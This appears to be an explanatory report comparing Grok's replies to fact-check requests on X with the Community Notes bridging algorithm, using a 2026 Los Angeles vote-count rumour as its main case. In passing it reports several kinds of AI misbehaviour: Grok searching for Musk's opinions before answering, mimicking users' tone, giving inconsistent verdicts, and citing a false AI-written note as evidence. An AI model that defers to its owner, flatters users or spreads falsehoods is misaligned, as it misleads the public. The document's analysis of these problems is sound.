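# AI Fact-Check Verdicts and Cross-Party Crowd Notes on Contested Political Claims

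## Two ways to settle a disputed political claim online

Someone who doubts a political claim on social media can consult an AI assistant or a crowd system. An AI assistant, such as Grok on X, replies with its own verdict. When people treat that verdict as settling whether the claim is true, the assistant is acting as an AI arbiter. A crowd system relies on agreement among users. In X's Community Notes, volunteers write short corrections and rate one another's, and a correction appears under a post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Researchers call this method bridging because it ranks content by support across a divide rather than total support.

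Both systems work on the same posts, but their results can differ widely, as they did for a rumour about a vote count in June 2026.

### The 24,000-vote rumour

Los Angeles held a nonpartisan primary for mayor on June 2, 2026. The leading candidates were the incumbent Karen Bass and the city councilwoman Nithya Raman, both Democrats, and Spencer Pratt, a Republican and former reality TV star. At about 8:35 that evening, news sites that rely on the Associated Press's automated feed added thousands of votes for Bass and Raman and none for Pratt. The feed delivered Pratt's votes one minute later, but people watching the count had already taken screenshots. Pratt gained the most votes of the three in the full update, with 21,870 to Bass's 12,850 and Raman's 9,521, according to the PolitiFact fact-check *No, Spencer Pratt didn’t get zero votes* (McCullough, 2026).

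Within two days, posts on X were claiming that Pratt had received 0 of 24,000 votes in a late-night "ballot drop". Elon Musk, who controls X, wrote that "they" were no longer even trying to hide the fraud.

A reader who sees one of these posts can reply "@grok is this true?" and usually get an answer quickly. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, measured a median delay of 59 seconds in a sample of such requests from January and February 2026. The answer depended on when the reader asked. According to DiResta (2026), *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, Grok's early replies described the zero as anomalous, while allowing that the data might be incomplete. Grok rejected the claim only once corrections had appeared online for it to find. It composes answers from its training data and a search of what people have posted, and in the first hours most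 of what people had posted was the rumour. DiResta gives no count of the early replies, so nobody can tell from this account how many readers Grok misled.

Readers who waited for a note saw none. In data downloaded on June 10, DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, with links to sources such as the county's results page, and eight argued that it was true. X shows a note to the public only if it reaches Helpful status, and none of the 60 did. Many people had rated the notes, but the raters had not agreed. Such notes keep the label Needs More Ratings, which is a little misleading because it also covers notes on which raters are deadlocked, as CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) explains.

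PolitiFact published its own verdict, False, on June 8, four days after the posts.

### What counts as a contested political fact

A contested political fact is a claim that evidence could settle but on which political camps disagree. The ballot rumour is one, because the county's log of every update would show a batch with no Pratt votes if one existed, and it contains none. Justin Grimmer, a Stanford political scientist, downloaded the data feed and found the two halves of the update 41 seconds apart, according to a Los Angeles Times story that also ran in the Miami Herald as *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies about LA vote count* (2026). The conservative Washington Examiner's *Voter fraud or a ‘red mirage’?* also reported that no batch excluded a major candidate. Bill Essayli, the Trump appointee who leads the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, called the claim false after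 his office reviewed the county's records. He had no motive to protect California's Democrats. Iyer's *DOJ debunks social media claim of discrepancy in LA mayor vote count* reports that he had alleged evidence of election fraud in the state earlier the same day.

The people who examined the records agreed across party lines, but the people rating notes did not. The definition depends on whether evidence could settle the claim, so a claim still belongs in the category even if one camp would refuse any evidence. DiResta thinks something close to that refusal happened here.

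The same election produced statements of other kinds, which neither system can settle in the same way:

- A value dispute. California accepts mail ballots for up to seven days after an election if voters posted them by election day. That is a fact about the law. Whether the state ought to wait so long is a question of how to weigh a quick result against a fuller count.
- A claim too vague to check. Donald Trump told NBC that US elections were like those of "a third-world country". Nobody could name the record that would prove this wrong.

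Predictions also can't be fact-checked when they are made, because the evidence that would settle them does not exist yet. Some still receive Community Notes. On Election Day in 2024, one of the most viewed posts to receive a note was a prediction by Barack Obama about the election result. In a sample of election posts, the newsletter Indicator found that only 67% of the 24 notes with Helpful status were on posts that could be fact-checked. The percentage is rough because there were so few notes.

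Posts often mix these kinds of claims. During the Los Angeles count, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck wrote that ChatGPT could not find one case in American history of a third-place candidate overtaking second place days after the election, and concluded that the city had "3rd world country elections". The historical claim can be checked, though a chatbot's failure to find an example is weak evidence for it. A single verdict of "true" or "false" on the whole post would hide the fact that the conclusion can't be checked.

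The definition also covers true claims that one camp refuses to believe, and these are common. Wack and Warren found that Grok judged 51.4% to be true among 19,042 questioned posts on which it gave a true or false verdict. These verdicts are Grok's own, though a second AI system agreed with most of a sample of them. Community Notes contributors can write a note confirming that a post is accurate, but X's rules prevent the note from ever appearing under the post.

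### From fact-checkers to crowds and chatbots

Before either system existed, professional fact-checkers did this work. They are journalists who choose a claim, consult records and experts, and publish a rating. One dataset that Wack and Warren use holds nearly 118,000 English-language reports from 39 fact-checking organisations, going back to 1995. Platforms later partnered with fact-checkers. In 2024, PolitiFact was working with TikTok and with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. X had no such partnership and left fact-checking to its users.

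X began testing crowd notes in January 2021, when it was still called Twitter, through a United States pilot named Birdwatch. The public record of notes begins on January 28 of that year. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and in November the company renamed the programme Community Notes and expanded it globally, according to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a paper that presents a dataset of the notes. Indicator reported that by 2025 almost 1.3 million people had enrolled and more than 280,000 had written at least one note. Roughly 90% of notes never reached the public.

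The model then spread to other platforms. On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its independent fact-checkers in the United States with a community system (LSE USAPP blog, 2025). TikTok launched a similar feature, and YouTube has announced one, though Indicator could find no trace of it in practice. X is the only company that publishes its data at scale, so most of what researchers know about crowd notes is about X.

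Grok began in 2023 as a chatbot for paying subscribers. By August 2024, state election officials were pressing Musk to correct the false ballot deadlines it was giving out (Fortune, 2024). In March 2025, X began letting users call on Grok inside a thread by tagging it under a post they doubted. Thomas Renault and colleagues, cited by Wack and Warren, counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI assistant with an account on X, between February and September 2025.

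Some of that demand may have drawn activity away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's arrival to project Community Notes activity for the next three. Requests for notes, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. A three-month trend can't rule out other causes, and the programme had been losing writers for much of 2025 anyway.

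The two approaches began to merge in September 2025, when X let AI programs propose notes for human contributors to rate.

### Who runs which system

X and Grok have the same owner. xAI, the company Musk founded to build Grok, acquired X on March 28, 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Both dates come from *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which SpaceX filed for its stock market listing. SpaceX estimated there that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing. SpaceX's shares began trading on June 12 (Michigan Public, 2026), and xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July (Gizmodo, 2026).

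One person therefore has final control over both the assistant and the rules of the crowd system. He has less direct control over what a given note contains. Contributors supply the ratings and many of the notes, and X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can check why a note did or didn't appear. DiResta used this public data to count the Los Angeles notes. Grok's answers come from the company's own model, and outsiders see only the replies. In the Los Angeles case, he was himself promoting the false claim. Grok still eventually rejected it, and DiResta attributes the missing notes to disagreement among raters and doesn't suggest that X interfered.

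The two systems also draw on each other, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems. In October 2025, an AI note writer proposed a note falsely claiming that an MSNBC clip of a "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025), an article from a small fact-checking site, reports that Grok then told users for days that the footage was old and cited the unapproved note as support. Proposed notes have also cited Grok as evidence, as some did in Los Angeles, where raters marked one such note Not Helpful.

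### Five measures

Comparing the systems takes five separate measures.

Accuracy is the share of a system's public answers that match the best available evidence. Some studies use professional fact-checkers to determine what that evidence supports, while others use official records or another AI model.

Speed is the time until the public can see an answer, measured either from when the post goes up or from when someone first questions it. The choice matters for Grok because it replies only when a user asks.

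Coverage is the share of questioned or misleading posts on which a system gives the public an answer. Coverage figures depend heavily on which posts are counted. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on 3.3% of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about, many of them accurate. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counted only false claims about the 2026 midterms and found no note on 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) observed that a note appears under the post for every later viewer, whereas Grok's replies often reach few people besides the one who asked. They also found that the posts people ask Grok about overlap little with the posts that get notes.

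Perceived legitimacy is whether people accept that a system is entitled to judge and judges fairly. People can accept an inaccurate system or reject an accurate one. A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust because it is accurate, even-handed and hard for any one group to control, but people may trust a system that is none of these.

Manipulation resistance is how hard it is for an interested party to change a system's answer without changing the evidence. CJR documented an attempt to manipulate Community Notes in March 2025. The owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked his subscribers to vote down a note on one of his X posts, and about a day later the note had lost its Helpful status.

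On the Los Angeles rumour, the measures pull against one another:

| Measure | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Leaned towards the rumour early, correct later | No public answer to score |
| Speed | Usually about a minute after a question | No note by June 10 |
| Coverage | Replies to users who asked | 0 of 29 posts |
| Perceived legitimacy | Some note writers cited it as an authority; raters rejected one such note | Any note shown would have had support from both camps |
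| Manipulation resistance | Early answers drew on the rumour's own posts | The eight notes backing the rumour stayed hidden |

Grok's speed made it less accurate, since it answered before there was a correction to find. If it had waited until the first news reports explained the lag, it would have been right, but readers would have had nothing from it while the claim was spreading. Community Notes faced a tradeoff between coverage and the last two measures in the table. Its requirement for agreement across camps kept eight false notes from the public, but also 51 accurate ones. Looking back in October, DiResta judged in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that this requirement makes notes seem more legitimate, but on intensely partisan subjects often keeps even a well-supported correction from appearing.

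## How an AI assistant reaches a verdict

When a user asks Grok to check a post, software collects the post and runs a search, a language model writes a reply, and the @grok account publishes it under the question. This takes about a minute, and nobody votes on the verdict before it appears. The verdict depends on choices the company made when it built the model, on what the search finds, and sometimes on how the user phrased the question.

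### From question to reply

When a reader replies "@grok is this true?" to one of the posts about the Los Angeles vote, the request names no claim. The model has to find one in the post, which may contain a number, a screenshot and an accusation. Wack and Warren classified 89.8% of answered requests as concerning a stated fact. About 5% asked whether an image or video was authentic, and 4.6% asked whether a quotation was genuine.

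Along with the post and the question, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes the version for the X bot that xAI made public in May 2025. The prompt described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and unwilling to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. It capped replies at 750 characters and required the model to answer in the language of the question and express any uncertainty. It also described the search results as a first pass that the model should not treat as its own beliefs. This implies that one step ran the search and a later step wrote the reply.

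The model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text from everything before it: the instructions, the post, the question and the search results. Some models write out intermediate reasoning first, but they produce it the same way. This process does not require the model to keep a tally of evidence for and against the claim. When people say that Grok "weighs" its sources, they mean that the sources affect which words come next.

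### What shapes the answer

The model is first trained on a huge body of text, which gives it general knowledge and some sense of which sources tend to be right. Training can't supply facts about events after it ended, such as last night's vote count.

The company then has people write or grade sample answers, and tunes the model towards the answers the company prefers. xAI, which calls these workers tutors, told them in an internal training document to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*. This kind of tuning can affect every answer, and readers have no practical way to see its effect on a particular answer.

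A system prompt is much easier to change than the model itself, because the model receives the prompt with each request and an edit takes effect without retraining. In July 2025 xAI added an instruction to assume that some information from the media is biased, and users soon complained of a rightward tilt, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune.

Outsiders can read some of these instructions. xAI promised to publish them after someone changed the prompt for Grok, its bot on X, without authorisation in May 2025, according to a company statement that VentureBeat reproduced. The company, now called SpaceXAI, still lists a public collection of the bot's prompts on its code-sharing page. But the published text may differ from the text in use. When Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI blamed a line in the system prompt, but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the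 line never appeared in the published history.

For a breaking story, the search results probably matter more than any of this. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh began verifying footage within hours. Grok named Factnameh in three replies the day before the attack, 147 on the day and 214 the day after, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). ASL19, which runs Factnameh, counted 560 mentions in 17 languages by April 8. Many concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab. Posts had falsely claimed that footage of the strike came from Afghanistan or Pakistan.

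An assistant's search can also miss good evidence because the publisher blocks AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI services. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked these crawlers and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a trial of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. The models did better when researchers supplied selected evidence.

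Search results can also counteract the operator's instructions. Grok's prompt expresses scepticism about mainstream media, but in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) used a tracker of fact-checking requests and observed that Grok still relies on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged.

A user's wording can change what an AI assistant searches for, and so change its answer. In July 2025 xAI explained why Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering some questions. If a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion of its own, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Asking what the evidence showed would have given the model less reason to run that search. Willison, who reproduces the explanation, notes that xAI responded by adding an instruction to rely on independent analysis. Grok also almost always mimics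 the user's tone and language, according to the Indian fact-checking site Alt News.

Another line in Grok 4's prompt, quoted by Willison, told the model to search for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions. This somewhat resembles bridging because it asks for material from more than one camp. But the model decides who the parties are and what to make of their evidence, and none of them has to accept the result.

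### Why the same claim gets different answers

In June 2025, in the first days of the Israel-Iran war, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. The poster said it was real and invited people to check with Grok. Users tagged the bot 353 times and it replied 312 times, providing an unplanned test of how it answers the same question repeatedly.

Grok's answers about the video conflicted, sometimes within the same minute. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that 31% of the replies posted before a Community Note appeared said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others called it fake, or placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Some cited words that weren't in the video.

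An assistant can give different verdicts on the same claim for two reasons. Language models usually choose each piece of text with some randomness, so identical inputs can lead to different replies, and an early difference can change the rest of the answer. The inputs also change as new posts and articles enter the search results, as happened in the airport case. The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 pm, and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. It went on to use the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though a few replies still treated the footage as real.

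An AI assistant sometimes gives consistent answers when asked about the same claim repeatedly. DFRLab examined more than 170 Grok replies about a claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. Grok consistently answered that it could not verify the claim.

Different models disagree more systematically, because their makers trained and tuned them differently and gave them different search tools. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third, they disagreed less sharply.

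Much of the disagreement seems to be over whether a claim is "true" or "mixed". When Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model recheck a sample of Grok's verdicts, it agreed with 84.2% of the "true" ones and 79.8% of the "false" ones, excluding claims it could not resolve. But of 167 claims on which Grok had given a mixed answer, Perplexity rated 100 accurate.

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, gave five leading models 1,000 claims that users had submitted to the company's platform. The models did not all give the same rating on 63% of the claims. This figure makes the disagreement sound worse than it is, because Lenz used a five-point scale and counted "True" and "Mostly True" as different answers. All the models had web search and the same prompt, so the differences came from the models and the searches they ran.

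The name "Grok" covers more than one source of answers. Developers can send the model questions from their own software through its programming interface, or API, and can write their own instructions and choose a version of the model. In *@Grok Is This True?*, versions of Grok reached through the API agreed with professional fact-checkers more often than the public bot did. Different instructions, a different model version or a later search could each produce such a gap.

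This makes many published tests hard to apply to what people see on X. The British charity Full Fact tested three versions of Google's Gemini through the API because it could not tell which version people were getting in the app or on the website. Full Fact also quotes a response saying that the same claims "were consistently debunked" on the Gemini site.

Brand names may become an even poorer guide to the model behind a product. In October 2026, Musk said that Grok Bot, an app that carries out tasks for its user, would use outside models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Despite its name, Grok Bot is separate from the @grok account.

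### Who asks, and who sees the reply

People ask Grok for more than fact-checks. *Asking Grok* examined a random sample of 169,137 posts invoking Grok, along with its replies, from the first twelve weeks after X introduced the feature in March 2025. It used an AI model to sort the requests by purpose. Two research assistants checked 500 of the labels and agreed with the model only moderately well, so the shares for each purpose are approximate.

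| Kind of request | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 36.6% | Who is in this picture? |
| Verification | 17.8% | Is this true? |
| Debate | 12.5% | Who is right? |
| Humour | 9.9% | Roast me, based on my posts |
| Understanding content | 4.4% | Explain this post |
| Harassment | 0.4% | Insults aimed at another user |

Casual chat, image generation and a residual category make up the rest. Some users making debate requests also treat Grok as an arbiter, asking it "Who is right?" Renault and colleagues, who used a different method and covered a longer period, found a lower share for fact-checking, 7.6% of interactions with Grok and Perplexity. Even so, "@grok is this true?" was the most common single message to the bot in its first six months on X, according to Indicator.

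About 80% of the requests in *Asking Grok* were replies to a post. Politics was the most common subject, at 38.0%, just ahead of entertainment. Slightly more than half of the requests were in languages other than English. People who appeared in the sample more than once were more likely to be pursuing a debate (18.6% of their requests, compared with 10.3% for the others) and less likely to be asking for verification.

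In the study's sample, 76.8% of users invoked Grok just once. This probably overstates how many people tried it and stopped. The figures from Renault and colleagues imply about 22 million interactions with the two bots over roughly seven months, so the sample included only a small fraction of them. Someone who used Grok several times that spring could easily appear in the sample only once.

The median reply had 44 impressions (the number of times X displayed it) and no likes, reposts or replies. The median verification request came 6.03 hours after the post it was about, by which time many people had presumably read the post and moved on.

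*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok, whose replies averaged 38.8 likes. Together with the other study's median of zero, this average suggests that a few popular replies get most of the attention, although the two studies sampled different conversations. Within the same conversation, Grok's replies drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer responses than people's replies did.

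### One author and no vote

Readers often have little to check a verdict against. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers in a sample from early 2026 named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. A phrase like "reports indicate" doesn't tell readers where to look, whereas a link to a county's results page lets them see whether the page supports the answer.

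Grok reaches its verdict without needing anyone else's agreement. Its reply doesn't show how firm the verdict is, whereas readers can see from a note's public ratings whether contributors were divided. A person who asked once about the airport video received one of the 312 answers, and nothing in it indicated that the next person might get the opposite answer.

Grok doesn't need anyone to agree before it gives a verdict, so it can answer almost anything. Wack and Warren recovered its answers about 24,439 posts. It called 40.0% of the posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to give a verdict on 2.1%. These figures leave out requests that went unanswered, and X now restricts Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high.

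The large share of "true" verdicts sets Grok apart from Community Notes, which can't display a confirmation, and from professional fact-checkers, who mostly choose claims they suspect are false. Only 11% of PolitiFact's articles rate a claim True or Mostly True, according to research that Wack and Warren cite. Grok checks whatever claims users submit, so someone who doubts an accurate post can learn that it is accurate.

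Users also ask Grok to settle value disputes. Migliarini and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which someone asked it to choose among three Nigerian presidential candidates on competence, capacity and credibility. Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge", citing his cleaner record.

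## How a bridging algorithm decides which notes to show

X decides whether to show a note mainly by estimating the note's support after adjusting for the raters' political leanings.

### From proposal to status

Contributors must have been active on X for at least six months, with a verified phone number and a clean record under the platform's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). They start by rating other people's notes and earn the right to write their own. X tells developers that a note can run to 280 characters and must include a link to a source. The writer must also classify the post as potentially misleading or not misleading.

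Other contributors rate the note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and can tick reasons, such as a missing or unreliable source. They can choose which notes to rate, although X also asks some of them for ratings through notifications. The software converts the three answers into 1, 0.5 and 0 and uses them to calculate the note score, which largely determines the note's status:

| Note score | Status | What the public sees |
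|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or higher | Helpful | The note, under the post |
| In between | Needs More Ratings | Nothing |
| Below −0.05 | Not Helpful | Nothing |

A note's status can change as more ratings arrive. Displaying a note attracts new raters, whose ratings sometimes remove its Helpful status. X locks the status after two weeks, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Four of that paper's seven authors work on Community Notes for xAI. In the paper's data from January 2025, only 4.0% of notes had Not Helpful status, so most hidden notes were in the middle category.

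### The model behind the score

An early version of Birdwatch, as the programme was then called, recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were Helpful. That rule favours whichever side has more raters. Twitter's researchers replaced it with the method described in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), and that method is still the core of X's system.

The method is called matrix factorisation and comes from recommender systems, which use people's past ratings to predict how someone will rate a film. Community Notes ratings form a similar table, with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Almost every cell is empty: in the pilot data, the median note had four ratings. The software looks for a few numbers per rater and per note that together come close to reproducing the ratings people actually gave. It predicts each one as follows:

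predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here u stands for the rater (the "user") and n for the note.

- μ is the overall tendency of raters to answer Helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of this rater. Someone who calls nearly everything Helpful has a high value.
- i_n is the note score, the part of the note's support that the other terms leave unexplained.
- f_u is the rater factor and f_n is the matching note factor. Their product is the effect of viewpoint. If both have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up, and if the signs differ it goes down.

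Community Notes uses only i_n to give each note a single score for everybody, whereas a film service would use the whole sum to make recommendations to one person.

The software gives similar factors to raters who tend to rate the same notes the same way, without anyone labeling them as left or right. On X, the main disagreement is usually political. Either camp could get the negative numbers, since reversing every sign would leave the products unchanged.

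The software chooses all the numbers together by making this total as small as possible:

sum over all ratings of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The squared errors measure how far the predictions are from the real ratings. The other terms penalise large values, a technique called regularisation, which limits how much a handful of ratings can affect the estimates. The weights come from Wojcik and colleagues, who considered showing a poor note worse than failing to show a good one. They therefore made the penalty on the note score five times as heavy as the one on the factors, so that viewpoint explains as much of the ratings as possible before the note's score rises.

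In the 2022 version, the software ran this fit twice. After the first run, it dropped raters who had agreed with the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many Not Helpful notes. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. The 66% test counted only ratings made before a note had a status, so that people couldn't pass it by copying the result.

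### A worked example

This example is simplified by treating the rater factors as known, leaving out the penalties, and assuming that μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for every rater.

Selvam and colleagues point out that, with those numbers fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. Each rater is a point on a graph, with the rater's factor on the horizontal axis and their rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the line that best fits these points is the note factor. The line's height at factor zero is the rating the model predicts from someone who leans neither way, and subtracting the baseline of 0.3 from that height gives the note score.

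| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at −0.5 | 9, all Helpful | 5, of whom 4 say Helpful |
| Raters at +0.5 | 1, Not Helpful | 5, of whom 4 say Helpful |
| Share of ratings that are Helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Height of the line at factor zero | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Note score | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reaches 0.40? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the line runs from 1 on the left to 0 on the right, so it crosses factor zero at 0.5. For Note B, the average is 0.8 on both sides, so the line is flat. Note B passes even though it has less support than Note A. Under the old 84% rule, Note A would have passed and Note B would have failed.

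More support from the same side would not raise Note A's score. If it had 99 supporters at −0.5 and the same one critic, the line would still run from 1 to 0. To reach a score of 0.40 with unanimous support on the left, the note would need an average rating of at least 0.4 on the right.

### What the penalties change

If nobody at +0.5 had rated Note A, the note would have no definite score without penalties, because any number of lines can pass through a single point. With the penalties of 0.15 and 0.03, its score could rise to only about 0.31, however many people at −0.5 called it Helpful. If the two penalties were equal, the limit would be 0.56 and the note could pass. The heavier penalty on the note score therefore stops a note from passing on one camp's unanimous support alone.

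Penalties also pull a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings. X applies the same penalty to every note, however many ratings it has. This has the same effect as adding a fixed number of imaginary ratings at factor zero, each equal to the baseline. With five of these, a number chosen only for illustration, Note B's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, because its ten real ratings would make up only two-thirds of the total. It would need 20 real ratings in the same proportions to reach 0.40. A note can therefore have broad approval and still need more raters.

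Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested how well the algorithm works when ratings are sparse. They ran X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew how helpful each note really was. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the notes that deserved to appear. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it missed around 40% even under favourable conditions. The sparse ratings are probably the main reason for the difference, though the simulated notes also varied more in quality in the second test.

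Who rates a note matters as well as how many people do. In the same simulations, the algorithm missed more good notes and showed more poor ones when raters stuck to notes from their own side, which left it without the ratings it relies on most, those from the other side.

### Why there is only one line of disagreement

The model could give each rater several factors, but X uses one. When Wojcik and colleagues tried a second factor on the pilot data, the typical error in predicting ratings held back from the fit fell only from 0.076 to 0.073, and the results became harder to interpret. The researchers expected to add factors as the programme grew, but X still had only one in 2026.

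Selvam and colleagues give another reason not to add factors. Extra factors might capture differences in taste, such as whether raters like jokes in a note. The system might then count agreement between people with different senses of humour as agreement across a political divide.

The small improvement from a second factor doesn't prove that raters disagree in only one way. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites research on legislatures, where votes can split along party lines even when members differ on several issues. A bridging system limited to one factor can't detect these other disagreements from its own output. If left and right agree on a note about immigration but immigrants in both camps object, the model may still count the note as broadly supported.

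### Rules added around the score

Besides a score of 0.40, X requires at least four Helpful ratings, and sometimes more, from raters on each side of factor zero. Note B has exactly four from each. According to Truong and colleagues, the note factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes whose support is too lopsided. Under this limit, a note in the worked example with unanimous support on the left would need an average above 0.5 on the right, instead of 0.4.

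The score a note needs rises to 0.50 if many raters tick a complaint such as missing or unreliable sources. A note that has already reached Helpful status can keep it if its score falls slightly below the threshold, in some cases until the score drops below 0.39. X also holds back some provisionally Helpful notes while it gathers more ratings, and runs separate checks for coordinated voting.

Meta started with X's algorithm but now measures helpfulness and consensus separately and combines them into one score, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. A note that passes on X might therefore fail on Facebook with the same ratings.

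### Why confirming notes never appear

A note that classifies a post as not misleading can't reach Helpful status, whatever its score. Wack and Warren found this restriction in the code X had published as of August 2026. Two rules can promote a note to Helpful, and neither applies to these notes. The rules that reject notes do apply to them, so raters can vote such a note down but can't get it displayed. Other raters can still see it as additional information, and reading it may lead them to reject a mistaken correction.

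Birdwatch originally gave confirming notes a status, as it did other notes, and two from 2021 still have Helpful status. Twitter stopped giving them statuses in March 2022, saying that raters often marked them as unnecessary. Later that year it brought back two of the three statuses, leaving out Helpful. According to X's documentation, the company plans to allow Helpful status eventually, while it continues to evaluate the notes' quality and usefulness.

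The ratings offer little support for Twitter's explanation. In 2022, raters ticked "doesn't need a note" on 11.2% of the Not Helpful ratings they gave confirming notes, compared with 49.4% for notes that called a post misleading. On posts that users had asked Grok about, confirming notes also received a higher share of Helpful ratings, 60.6% against 50.0%. But across the whole programme since 2023, confirming notes have done slightly worse than other notes.

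A post can be literally accurate but misleading in context, and a note confirming it could strengthen the misleading impression. Wack and Warren propose testing for this effect and holding confirming notes to the same standards of evidence and agreement as other notes.

The rule also affects how much credit bridging deserves in the Los Angeles case. Anyone arguing that the ballot rumour was true would normally have classified the post as not misleading. The eight notes supporting the rumour therefore probably couldn't have appeared even if both camps had liked them.

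### What the score measures

The note score measures support that raters' leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain. The formula doesn't compare the note with evidence, and Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that notes are "not guaranteed to meet a minimum bar of accuracy". Raters judge helpfulness, which also depends on clarity and tone, so an accurate, well-sourced note can fail because raters find it combative.

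*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines the general goal of bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. Accuracy isn't part of that definition. The paper contrasts bridging with ranking by engagement, which favours posts that attract clicks and replies and so can reward people for being inflammatory.

Ovadya and Thorburn want to make conflict more constructive, not to make everyone believe the same things. Their examples include Polis, a tool that Taiwan has used for public consultations. Participants vote on one another's comments, and the software groups people with similar voting patterns and shows how much support each comment has in each group. This can reveal common ground on a policy, but it can't establish how many votes a candidate received. Meta also limits what it claims for its own system, saying on its *Community Notes* page that it doesn't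 think it should be an arbiter of truth.

In an early Twitter test, a survey in December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues showed some people a post alone and others the same post with a note. Notes chosen by the bridging algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree with the post's misleading content, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. A second survey, in April 2022, found a reduction of about 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. A persuasive but false note could also reduce agreement, so the surveys can't show that the notes were accurate.

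### From agreement to accuracy

Community Notes can serve as a fact-checker only if there is reason to think that notes supported by both camps are more likely to be true. The usual argument is that partisans tend to accept false claims that suit their own side, and their opponents are more likely to spot them. If both sides approve a note, partisan bias is less likely to explain its success.

As a hypothetical example, suppose left-wing and right-wing raters each approve an accurate note 70% of the time. Left-wing raters also approve a false note that flatters the left 70% of the time, but right-wing raters approve it only 20% of the time. Approval from a left-wing rater is then no evidence of accuracy, because both notes are equally likely to get it.

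With one rater from each side, both approve the accurate note 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and the false one 14% of the time (0.7 × 0.2). If half of all proposed notes were accurate, about 78% of those approved by both raters would be accurate. The increase from 50% to 78% comes entirely from the right-wing rater's approval, because the left-wing rater approves both notes equally often.

This calculation relies on three assumptions, each of which can be wrong: raters judge independently, the two camps make different mistakes, and raters at least somewhat favor accurate notes, which is more likely if they check the sources.

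Raters stop judging independently when someone tells them how to vote. Besides the Telegram appeal of March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* reports at least 20 other instances in which that channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes. Raters can also influence one another without a campaign. If ten people approve a note because they all read the same viral thread, their ratings provide much less evidence than ten separate checks. The filter that drops raters who often disagree with the result may make this worse, since it gives people a reason to guess what the crowd will decide.

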